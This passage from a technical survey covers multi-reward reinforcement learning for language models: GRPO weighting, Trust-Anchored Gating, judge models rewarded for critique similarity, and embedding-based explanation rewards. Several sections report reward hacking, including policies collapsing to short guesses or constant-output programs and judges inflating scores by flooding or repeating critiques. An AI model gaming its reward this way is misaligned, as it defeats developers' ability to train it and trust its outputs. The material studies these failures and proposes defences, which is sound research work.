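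Standardising each reward separately also means that multiplying a reward by a weight beforehand has no effect in any group. A developer who wants unequal influence has to apply the weights afterwards, as in GDPO, which also standardises rewards separately. Equal influence doesn't make two rewards equally easy to earn. Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but in simulations by Li and colleagues, MO-GRPO also settled on the shortcut when compatibility was low. With ρ at 0.9, the compatibility threshold was 0.18, and above it the result depended on the starting policy.

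### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on difficult problems from the Big-Math dataset. Training lasted 500 steps, and responses could have up to 512 tokens. Li and colleagues combined the selection signal with one of two extra rewards:

- **Brevity.** The reward is 1 if the response has fewer than 200 tokens. Short correct solutions exist, so the two rewards are compatible.
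- **Negative answer.** The reward is 1 if the final answer is below zero, which is right for only about 5 percent of the problems. It imitates a flawed grader from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a study of how to detect reward hacking.

The table shows pass@4, the percentage of the 1,498 test problems for which at least one of four responses was correct. Differences of about two points could be noise.

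| Training reward or method | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 extra | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Lagrangian | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
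| Dr.GRPO, equal sum | 17.4 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 3.9 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, both models stopped working problems out and wrote only a guessed answer, in about nine tokens, compared with more than 300 for models trained on correctness alone. The 4-billion-parameter model still did better than before training, probably because its original responses averaged 497 tokens and many must have hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Correctness-only training is therefore the fairer baseline, and pass@4 was 41 points below it. With the negative-answer reward, almost every response ended in a negative number.

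Weighting correctness at 0.9 and the extra reward at 0.1 guarantees that any right answer earns more than any wrong one, but these weights failed in three of the four cases. On the smaller model with the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues tried five weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the extra reward. Smaller weights delayed the shift to negative answers, but all five runs ended with nearly 100 percent negative answers and 2 to 3 percent accuracy, compared with 31 percent for correctness-only training.

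The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward. The 0.9/0.1 sum reached 61.6, close to the 63.4 of correctness-only training, and only 4.1 percent of answers were negative. The reason isn't clear. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate before training than the smaller model, so it can't have started with fewer all-wrong groups. It may have learned to solve problems quickly enough for mixed groups to become common before the shortcut did. Or the run may have been too short for the shortcut to take over. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the equal sum with the same extra reward matched the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of the run, but then fell to 4.4 percent, against 70.8 percent for correctness-only training.

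Under the minimum of the two rewards, a response receives a reward only if it is both correct and short (or both correct and negative). Although wrong answers receive nothing, this rule also produced nine-token guesses. Long correct solutions receive nothing either, so a lucky guess may have been the easiest way to get any reward.

The Lagrangian method adapts the one by Moskovitz and colleagues, but requires at least 50 percent of responses to earn the extra reward, and raises or lowers that reward's weight to meet the target. Once the rate passes 50 percent, the weight falls to zero within about twenty updates and training continues on correctness alone. In the brevity runs accuracy still did not recover, presumably because the policy had almost stopped writing the longer solutions that a correctness reward could reinforce. Removing a harmful reward term may therefore come too late to restore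 accuracy. But the weight could never become negative, so the experiment doesn't test an upper limit on the extra reward.

A small KL penalty did not stop the easy reward from displacing correctness, and one a hundred times larger kept the policy so close to its starting point that it learned almost nothing. Liu and colleagues also observed that when one reward is much easier than the others, a model often maximises the easy one regardless of how the rewards are weighted.

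### Results on programming problems

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes every test. One extra reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do, and the other to programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. They used 3,741 problems for training and 185 for testing. The figures are again pass@4 percentages.

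| Training reward or method | 1.7B, under 60 ms | 1.7B, under 3 ms | 4B, under 60 ms | 4B, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.6 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Correctness only | 32.5 | 32.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Equal sum | 9.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Dr.GRPO, equal sum | 13.2 | 0.8 | 39.1 | 7.5 |
| MO-GRPO | 14.8 | 1.6 | 37.2 | 12.3 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 35.5 | 33.5 | 59.5 | 58.5 |

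Every method without a gate did worse than the untrained model. The smaller model, trained on the equal sum, learned to write programs that print a constant without reading their input. Accuracy fell to zero in one case, possibly because a constant rarely passes a whole set of tests, whereas a mathematics model can sometimes guess a number correctly.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays the extra reward only when the answer is right. With one extra reward the formula is

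R = P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments, so a wrong answer earned 0 whether or not it met the extra condition. A right answer earned 0.5, or 1 if it also met the condition. When every answer in a group was wrong, every reward was 0 and the extra reward had no effect on the policy.

In the model with the shortcut and the attempt, the attempt's average reward now exceeds the shortcut's by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). Theorem 2, the counterpart of Theorem 1, shows that if η is below 1 and ρ is above 0, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the attempt to 1 from any starting point, for every positive λ. The weight λ doesn't have to be chosen carefully, because a wrong answer gets no reward at any value of λ.

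The experiments mostly agree with the theorem. With the negative-answer reward, gating matched correctness-only training on both Qwen3 models in the table, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and two Llama models. With the brevity reward, gating shortened responses by 33 and 44 percent and lowered pass@4 by 2.8 and 5.3 points. On the smaller model, single-response accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 percent as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0 percent for correctness-only training and 11.9 percent for the equal sum.

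However, with gating, 38.6 percent of the smaller model's responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7 percent after correctness-only training, even though these responses earned no reward. The policy probably learned brevity from its right answers and then applied it to problems that needed more work. The two Llama models lost more accuracy, scoring 65.7 and 62.7 percent with gating and 76.6 percent without a brevity reward. Every other method that shortened their responses also lowered their accuracy.

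The formula needs an anchor, which is the reward that controls the gate. A developer would normally choose correctness when it is available, but Li and colleagues describe a procedure that doesn't require knowing which reward matters most. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved, and choose the reward that moved the model least as the anchor. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will push the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before.

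Their measure is the reverse KL divergence per token. This is the KL divergence that Gao and colleagues used, calculated from the trained copy's responses and divided by their average length. The forward version uses the starting model's responses and can miss a new shortcut. Suppose the starting model takes a shortcut once in a million responses and the trained copy takes it half the time, with its other responses unchanged. The reverse divergence for a whole response is about 6.2, but the forward divergence is about 0.7 because the starting model's responses almost never include the shortcut.

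In all eight comparisons on mathematics and programming, the copy trained on the extra reward moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as the copy trained on correctness. Under the forward measure, brevity would have been the anchor for the 4-billion-parameter model, because its divergence was 0.15, compared with 0.68 for correctness.

The procedure works only if at least one reward has no such shortcut. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a small movement from the model's usual behaviour doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what the developer wants. A similarity score might pass the test because a model can imitate ordinary-looking explanations without moving far. The other limitations they list are the extra training runs required, the assumption that exactly one reward has priority, and a theory that covers only two binary rewards.

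### From binary rewards to graded scores

With graded scores, the weight also cancels in groups where every answer is right. Suppose four correct responses have similarities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a gate adds the similarity score only when the answer is right. Each reward is then w₁ + w·s, where s is the similarity. Subtracting the mean removes w₁, and dividing by the standard deviation removes w. The advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The correct response with an advantage of −1.34 becomes less likely, although correctness-only training would have given it an advantage of zero.

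The size of the differences also cancels out. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight correct responses, one of which has a lower extra score than the other seven. Under GDPO with equal weights, that response's advantage before any later rescaling is −2.47, whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. A wrong answer in a group of four perfect and four wrong responses gets only −1.87. A trivial difference in style can therefore be penalized more than a wrong answer.

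Experiments by Leng and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice, including when the extra reward is graded. They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a gated length reward, which was full up to a set length and fell to zero at twice that length. Writing also had a gated score from a reward model. Dropping all the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by more than seven points on every model, but lowered the writing score by more than four. Halving their weight helped mathematics far less. Ordinary GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also stayed more than six points behind on mathematics, because the length reward still ranked the correct answers. Part of the loss may come from the shorter solutions themselves, as with the Llama models above.

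The same full-strength ranking can be useful if the score favours better responses. Gwak and Ritter trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. They added a small gated reward for a pattern in how the model's uncertainty varies over a response. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 points higher than after the same training without this reward.

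The algebra carries over exactly from binary rewards to similarity scores, but Theorem 1 does not, because its shortcut always earns the full extra reward, as a nine-token guess does under a brevity reward. No comparably simple trick guarantees high similarity to a reference text that the policy can't see, and learning to write such a text may also teach the policy to solve the problem. In Gulluk and Gevaert's medical-image experiments, accuracy rose even though similarity had the same weight as an exact match. Whether a similarity score displaces correctness probably depends on how much easier the score is to raise than accuracy, and the experiments with synthetic rewards can't settle that question.

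## Judges trained to pick the better answer and explain the choice

Developers who train judges face in practice the problem that the multi-reward experiments studied with synthetic extra rewards. A judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique comparing them as its rationale, and picks the better one. Developers use judges to choose among a model's responses and to supply rewards when training other models. The selection signal is 1 if the judge's pick matches the human preference and 0 otherwise. The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, called RM-NLHF, adds a reward for similarity between the judge's critique and a human-written critique of the same two responses.

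### Right choices with flawed critiques

A judge always chooses between two options, so it is more likely to guess correctly than it would be with more options. Developers of mathematics models can drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer, but a comparison of two responses can't be rewritten this way.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picked the right one, but its critique called both answers factually correct and praised the winner's structure. The human critique faulted the other answer for historical errors. If the reward depended only on the choice, this judgment would receive full reward.

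To find out how common such cases are, the researchers tested several models on HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons with human preferences and written critiques. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how well each model's critique agreed with the human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26.10 percent of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 33.62 percent and a 7-billion-parameter judge for 44.24 percent. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

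These rates depend heavily on the measure. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, had Gemini 3 Pro compile a reference judgment from several people's reviews, then asked it whether each critique captured the main reasons in that judgment. By this measure, only 12.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right choices on HelpSteer3 had flawed critiques. Both measures rely on agreement with a reference. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object that a critique may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on unsupported claims. The true share of unsound critiques could therefore be higher or lower than either figure.

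Training on choices alone can make critiques worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human critiques into separate reasons and counted how many of them a judge also gave. The share fell from 25.1 to 21.1 percent during training on choices alone. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent of the total. Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge in the same way. On HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of right choices with flawed critiques also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. For their 8-billion-parameter judge this share hardly changed, so the decline isn't inevitable. (Models that grade mathematical proofs have a similar weakness, since they can give the right mark while citing faults that don't exist.)

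Lai and colleagues tested whether flawed critiques matter when a developer uses only a judge's choices. They compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B at 74.7 percent and Qwen3-14B at 74.1 percent. Flawed critiques accompanied 59.0 percent of RRM-32B's right choices and 40.0 percent of Qwen3-14B's. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model in separate runs. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model's benchmark scores kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The judges differ in more than their critiques, so the experiment doesn't prove that the critiques caused the collapse, but it does show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide to how it will perform as a source of reward.

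### Measuring similarity to a human critique

Before choosing a soft score for critiques, the RM-NLHF researchers tested several candidates on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. In one method, a language model read the prompt, the two responses and the critique, then judged whether the critique was accurate. In the others, a language model listed the points in the human critique and the judge's critique, then calculated precision, recall or F1 from the matches. One version used all the points, and another used only the core points, which were decisive enough to justify the choice on their own. The table shows the percentage of critiques on which three of these methods agreed with the hand labels.

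| Scoring model | Direct verdict | F1, all points | F1, core points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 |

With 49 examples, each critique accounts for about two percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's results on all points and on core points differ by only one critique. The researchers chose GPT-5 mini with F1 on core points because it costs much less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This combination agreed with 42 of the 49 labels, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 93 percent.

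With GPT-5 mini, similarity scoring produced 42 correct labels and direct verdicts produced 24, a difference too large to be chance. However, the similarity methods had access to the human critique and the direct method didn't. The test shows that a human critique is useful, but a judge model that also read it might have done as well as the similarity score.

This measure is much stricter than word overlap. Two points match only if they have the same meaning and both praise or both criticize the same response, so praise of A's detail doesn't match praise of B's detail. Each of the judge's points can match only once. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, that error is the only reference point that counts.

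F1 is 2 × matches / (judge's points + human points). A critique that names only the one fatal error scores 1. Adding one unrelated core point lowers the score to 0.67, and adding two lowers it to 0.5. The reward counts a critique as good only if its F1 is above 0.5, so this critique fails with two unrelated core points.

### A gated reward

The full reward for a judgment is

- −1 if the format is invalid,
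- 0 if the choice is wrong,
- 1 + λ · process if the choice is right.

Here "process" is 1 for a good critique and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. When every format is valid, the formula differs from Trust-Anchored Gating only by a constant factor of 1 + λ. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that factor, so the two rules give identical advantages.

The researchers justify the gate with their finding that wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques, so it withholds little deserved credit. Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for mathematics problems, where grading wrong answers helped.

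As with other gated rewards under GRPO, when every choice in a group is right, the critique score alone determines which attempts are reinforced, whatever the value of λ. Such groups should be common when there are only two options. If a judge is right 75 percent of the time and its eight attempts are independent, all eight will be right for 10 percent of prompts. The real share is probably higher, because attempts at the same prompt tend to agree. In these groups, a scorer that is wrong about one critique in seven can make a sound judgment less likely.

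Even so, the reward worked better than one for choices alone in a first experiment on HelpSteer3. The researchers trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, one based on Qwen (7B parameters) and one on Llama (8B). From about training step 70, both were more accurate with the critique score than without it.

### Updating the scorer during training

Few datasets include human critiques. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the main training set, about 22 percent, had them. Using the critique score where a human critique existed and the choice alone elsewhere did worse than using the choice alone everywhere. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals from the two kinds of data, but they didn't test this explanation.

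Their solution is a learned scorer called MetaRM. It is a copy of the judge with a new final layer that outputs a single number. From the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique, it predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have produced. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction. On the remaining comparisons, a right choice earns

R = 1 + max(0, prediction − 1)

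and a wrong choice still earns 0. The checker continues to decide whether the choice is right, and MetaRM affects only the bonus.

The researchers first trained MetaRM on critiques that the judge wrote before reinforcement learning. When they kept MetaRM frozen during the judge's training, its accuracy gradually fell because the judge's critiques changed and MetaRM had learned only from the early ones. ROUGE similarly became uninformative on the later summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, although they had not trained on ROUGE. A frozen MetaRM is more vulnerable to this problem because the judge is also trained to raise MetaRM's scores.

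The updated version repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. The judge writes new critiques for a batch of comparisons.
2. GPT-5 mini scores those that have a human critique to compare with.
3. MetaRM trains on these scores.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the other critiques, and the judge trains on all the rewards.

MetaRM then stayed accurate, measured by its agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro's similarity scores on held-out comparisons. To test whether this improved the judge, the researchers hid half of HelpSteer3's human critiques and tried different rewards on that half. The table gives the judge's average accuracy, in percent, on seven benchmarks.

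| Reward where human critiques were hidden | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 53.47 | 61.68 |
| Choice and frozen MetaRM | 54.93 | 62.73 |
| Choice and updated MetaRM | 55.52 | 63.56 |
| Updated MetaRM without the checked choice | 55.79 | 61.43 |

Updating MetaRM added 0.6 and 0.8 points, less than the frozen version had already added. Faster updating, with twice the learning rate and two passes over each batch, reduced the Qwen judge's score to 54.07, below its result with a frozen scorer.

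Removing the exact check on the choice gave mixed results. MetaRM's prediction already reflects whether the choice is right, so this version replaces an exact signal with an estimate. The Qwen judge did slightly better, but the Llama judge lost about two points on average, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0 to 35.6 percent.

Updating addresses drift in the scorer, but it doesn't correct errors in the similarity measure that supplies MetaRM's training targets. If GPT-5 mini gives a bad critique a high score, MetaRM will learn to do the same, and it will learn this sooner if it is updated more often.

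### How much the critique score and the gate added

The main ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and all 164,062 comparisons. Averaged over the seven benchmarks in the table, the full method scores 0.6344. The average falls to 0.6158 without the critique score and to 0.6282 without the gate, when wrong choices also earn the critique score. The printed average for the full method is higher, at 0.6481, because it includes only six of the benchmarks.

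| Version | Printed average | Average over seven benchmarks | Loss compared with full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.6481 | 0.6344 | |
| Without the critique score | 0.6158 | 0.6158 | 0.0186 |
| Without the gate | 0.6282 | 0.6282 | 0.0062 |

The critique score therefore added 1.9 percentage points, not 3.2, although accuracy rose on every benchmark. The gate added only 0.6 points, with gains on five benchmarks and losses on two, which could be chance. The training curves give a better reason to keep the gate. The versions with and without it began alike, but in the version without it, which also rewarded critiques of wrong choices, the similarity of the judge's critiques to human ones later stagnated or fell.

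RM-NLHF was trained to write critiques similar to human ones, so measuring that similarity is a circular test. The researchers therefore also tested whether the critiques were useful. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two responses and a critique, and told it to write a new response by making only the changes the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2 percent of the edited programs were correct with critiques from RM-NLHF and 82.3 percent with critiques from a judge trained on choices alone. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the figures were 68.4 and 67.0 percent. Imitating human wording would raise similarity scores more easily than it would improve edits, so some of the improvement in the critiques is probably real.

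### Floods of critiques and repeated critiques

The researchers also describe two kinds of reward hacking they encountered while developing the method. The first arose when they used recall as the similarity measure. The judge learned to write too many critiques, which raised the training reward but lowered benchmark accuracy.

Recall does not penalize a judge for listing false faults. If the human critique names one fatal error and the judge lists twenty possible faults that include it, recall is 1, the same as for a critique that names only the real error. F1 is 2 × 1 / (20 + 1), or about 0.10. Yet recall over all points, calculated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest agreement of any method in the 49-example test, at 93.9 percent. The critiques in that test came from a judge that had not been trained on recall, so it had not learned to raise its score by listing extra faults. A measure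 can therefore rank first in a test on existing text and still fail once a policy is trained on it.

The second hack appeared with F1 and MetaRM when training ran longer. The judge began repeating the same critiques, and its responses became extremely long. The process reward rose implausibly high, while the reward for correct choices fell.

Repetition should raise F1 only if the scorer counts repeated points as separate matches. Suppose the human critique makes three points and the judge makes one of them. The correct F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, which just misses the threshold. If the judge states that point three times and the scorer counts three matches, F1 becomes 1. MetaRM could fail differently, because it estimates a reward from the text without counting anything. The paper does not identify which scorer rewarded the repetition.

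The fix was a new first step in GPT-5 mini's instructions, in which it checks for repeated points and returns a score of 0 if it finds any. This blocks simple repetition, but a judge could still try rewording the same point.

The paper also doesn't state whether the gate was on during this run. According to a later appendix, the gate fixed training instability caused by the imperfect similarity score, so the hack may have happened before the researchers added it. But the description doesn't connect the two, and accuracy can fall even with a gate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that, for a reward of the same form, maximising the average reward is still different from maximising accuracy.

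For example, suppose λ is 0.5. A judge that is right 75 percent of the time and writes good critiques for 40 percent of its right choices averages a reward of 0.75 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.90. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time, and whose critiques score as good for 80 percent of its right choices, averages 0.70 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.98. Training would favour the second judge even if its critiques scored well only because they were repetitive.

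### Results from other groups

The benefit of RM-NLHF almost disappeared when Li, Wang and colleagues re-ran it as a baseline for their own method, EnGRICH. They used 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, six of which were also in the original experiments.

| Method | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
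| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

The re-run used different starting models, less data and training that adjusted only a small set of added weights. Any of these might explain the result. Researchers may also tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. Still, a gain of 1.9 points in the original experiments and changes of 0.3 and −0.2 in the re-run are weak evidence that rewarding similarity to human critiques improves a judge's choices.

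EnGRICH keeps the gate but replaces the single similarity score with a list of points that a good critique should make. One model, trained first on human critiques, writes the list, and another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e for the three counts, the score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

EnGRICH also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so λ keeps its effect when every choice is right. When every choice is wrong and the gate leaves nothing to learn from, the judge revises one of its failed critiques using the list. If the revision leads to the right choice, it replaces the original critique.

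In a separate ablation on the Gemma judge, removing the critique score while keeping these revisions raised the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 17.1 to 25.8 percent, and accuracy fell on six of seven benchmarks. However, the formula doesn't count points that aren't on the list, so a judge could add any number of irrelevant remarks without penalty, much as it could with recall. There is no sign that this happened, since EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods.

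Wang and colleagues obtained larger gains with a stricter gate that multiplies the critique score by the selection signal, so a right choice with no matching reasons gets no reward. Average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 76.8 percent with choice-only training to 82.9 percent for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and from 80.3 to 84.6 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. The judge recovered 37.2 percent of the human reasons, up from 25.1 percent before training. On creative writing, with critiques by different people, that share rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 percent, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new material.

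They also tried rewarding only the critique. The judge then made choices that contradicted its own reasons, the reverse of guessing the choice and explaining it badly. Rewarding both the choice and the critique seems necessary for the two to agree.

A human reference may be less essential. Sun and colleagues score a critique on whether its claims are supported, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether the supported claims justify the choice. They take the geometric mean of the three scores, so high scores on two can't easily offset a low score on the third. Rewarding judges for this score as well as the choice raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 60.9 to 64.1 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, and from 51.2 to 54.8 percent for a Llama judge of the same size.

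Sun and colleagues also used a different training method, scoring a fixed collection of judgments first and then training the judge on pairs of better and worse ones. Because the judge never received scores for new critiques during training, it couldn't learn by trial and error to hack the reward through flooding or repetition.

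## Explanations scored by their closeness to a reference text

RM-NLHF uses a language model to match each critique with a human one, point by point. Developers who train models to explain exam answers often use a soft score that takes less compute. A formula compares the whole explanation with a reference text and returns one number. The formula may compare embeddings, count shared words or look for particular facts, and each method leaves different errors unpenalized.

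### An embedding reward for exam explanations

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams and explain the answers. The questions cover biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and logic. Tutors had written a step-by-step explanation for each question, which serves as the reference. Training started with textbooks and worked examples, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO with six responses per question.

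The reward is the unweighted sum of four terms:

- **Similarity.** A score, roughly between 0 and 1, for how close the explanation is to the tutor's.
- **Correctness.** 1 if the final answer exactly matches the right one.
- **Format.** 1 if the explanation and the answer are inside the required tags.
- **Reasoning block.** 1 if the response contains any text in the space reserved for reasoning.

Once the model has learned the format, the last two terms are the same for every response, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The remaining terms, correctness and similarity, have equal weights, so raising average similarity by 0.1 increases the average reward as much as raising accuracy by ten percentage points.

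The similarity term isn't a plain cosine. Pappone and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between explanations is generally high, presumably because they share a language, a subject and a tone. They therefore subtract a baseline and rescale the result:

similarity reward = 4 · ( cos(g, t) − cos(g, a) )

Here g is the embedding of the generated explanation, t is the embedding of the tutor's explanation, and a is the average embedding of randomly chosen explanations from the dataset. For example, a vague explanation might have a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the tutor's text and 0.78 to the average, while a specific one has 0.86 and 0.70. Their similarities to the tutor's text differ by only 0.06, but their rewards are 0.08 and 0.64.

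Subtracting a fixed number would have no effect under GRPO because GRPO already subtracts the group mean. This baseline works because it differs from response to response, so a text equally similar to every explanation gets almost no credit. The factor of 4, like any other weight, matters only when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

Because of the subtraction, a perfect copy of the tutor's explanation can earn less than the maximum reward. The copy earns 4 · (1 − cos(t, a)), but the formula allows up to 4 · √(2 − 2 · cos(t, a)). If cos(t, a) is 0.75, the copy earns 1.00 and the maximum is 2.83. A text that exaggerated whatever makes the tutor's explanation unusual could therefore score higher than the explanation itself. This weakness is theoretical, since there may be no readable text whose embedding does this, and in practice the rewards stayed between 0 and 1.

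Pappone and colleagues compared rewards by replacing the similarity term with ROUGE-L or with a score from a judge model. Three other language models then compared the resulting explanations in pairs, without being told which version had produced each one. The table gives the Elo ratings calculated from these comparisons. A version rated 47 points above another should win about 57 percent of their comparisons.

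| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1467 |
| Textbooks | 1504 |
| Textbooks and worked examples | 1485 |
| GRPO with embedding similarity | 1554 |
| GRPO with embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| GRPO with a judge model | 1481 |

The embedding reward did best, and ROUGE-L did no better than training on textbooks alone. The judge's scores did not improve on the worked examples, and the results varied more from run to run.

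Accuracy on a separate set of reasoning questions was almost identical for the three explanation rewards, at 58.1 percent with embeddings and 58.0 percent with ROUGE-L or the judge. The starting model scored 46.5 percent. The embedding reward therefore improved the explanations, as rated by language models, without lowering accuracy relative to the other two rewards. But no GRPO run rewarded correctness without also rewarding explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanation rewards help or hurt accuracy in general. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could still game the embedding score, though they report no case of it.

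### A threshold instead of a baseline

A threshold is another way to make a narrow range of cosines more useful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Tibetan–Chinese translation and on writing Tibetan headlines. With s for the cosine similarity to the reference and τ for the threshold, the reward is

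- 0 if s ≤ τ,
- (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ.

They set τ to about the similarity the model reached after brief supervised training. If τ were 0.5, a similarity of 0.45 would give a reward of 0, and a similarity of 0.75 would give a reward of 0.5. Unlike Pappone and colleagues' baseline, a threshold never changes the order of two responses that score above it. It mainly stops GRPO from ranking bad responses by small, meaningless differences.

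The embedding model covers several languages, so a text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese could in principle score well. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking and add a second reward for keeping to one language, which a program checks by looking at the script. In a run that rewarded embedding similarity and BLEU, a word-overlap measure for translation, but left out the language check, the model often mixed the two languages.

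The mixing is an observed failure, but it doesn't look like reward hacking. Similarity on the test set fell from 0.56 before reinforcement learning to 0.23 in that run, whereas it was 0.72 with the embedding reward and the language check. If the policy had exploited the embedding score, similarity should have risen. No run used the embedding score alone, so BLEU may have contributed to the failure.

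Higher similarity also didn't reliably mean better text. On headlines, a model with only supervised training scored slightly higher than the reinforcement-learning model on similarity, 0.65 to 0.64, and led by more on ROUGE-L, 0.31 to 0.25. But a judge model chose the reinforcement-learning model's headlines in 51 percent of comparisons and the supervised model's in 35 percent.

### Matching facts on a path

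Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, compared two scores for a model's reasoning, one for word overlap with a reference text and one for mentioning specific facts. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. Triples joined end to end form a path. Kansal and Jha generated 24,660 multiple-choice training questions from paths of one to three facts in a medical knowledge graph. Each training question comes with the path that answers it and a reference reasoning text written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested their models on 3,675 questions that needed two to five facts.

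They tried four rewards:

- **Correctness.** The plain version is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A version with a penalty gives 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.
- **Jaccard similarity.** The overlap between the distinct words of the model's reasoning and those of the reference reasoning.
- **Thinking quality.** Half of this score is for writing more than 20 characters, 30 percent is for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20 percent is for numbered lists.
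- **Path alignment.** Coverage is the share of the words naming the path's entities (its diseases, drugs and so on) that occur in the model's reasoning. The reward is 1.2 · coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two of these words occur, with a maximum of 1.5.

The last three also shrink when the text repeats itself.

In the first set of experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained directly with GRPO. It answered 64.98 percent of the test questions correctly before training. The table shows its accuracy after training, in percent.

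| Training questions | Correctness | Correctness and Jaccard | Correctness and path alignment | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36 | 68.03 | 67.51 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 67.56 | 65.74 | 64.24 | 68.44 |
| 24,660 | 70.18 | 65.77 | 68.41 | 68.44 |

Adding Jaccard similarity or path alignment lowered accuracy at every size, by 1.3 to 4.4 points. Most of these differences could individually be due to chance, but all six were decreases. Gulluk and Gevaert found the opposite with their similarity score for medical images. Path alignment had no clear advantage over Jaccard similarity here, since it did worse at two of the three sizes.

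The picture changed when the model first had supervised training on 19,660 of the questions and then GRPO on the other 5,000.

| Reward in GRPO | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 70.86 |
| Path alignment | 79.29 |
| Plain correctness | 79.46 |
| Correctness with penalty | 79.54 |
| Plain correctness and path alignment | 68.03 |
| Correctness with penalty and path alignment | 82.20 |
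| All four, with plain correctness | 55.21 |

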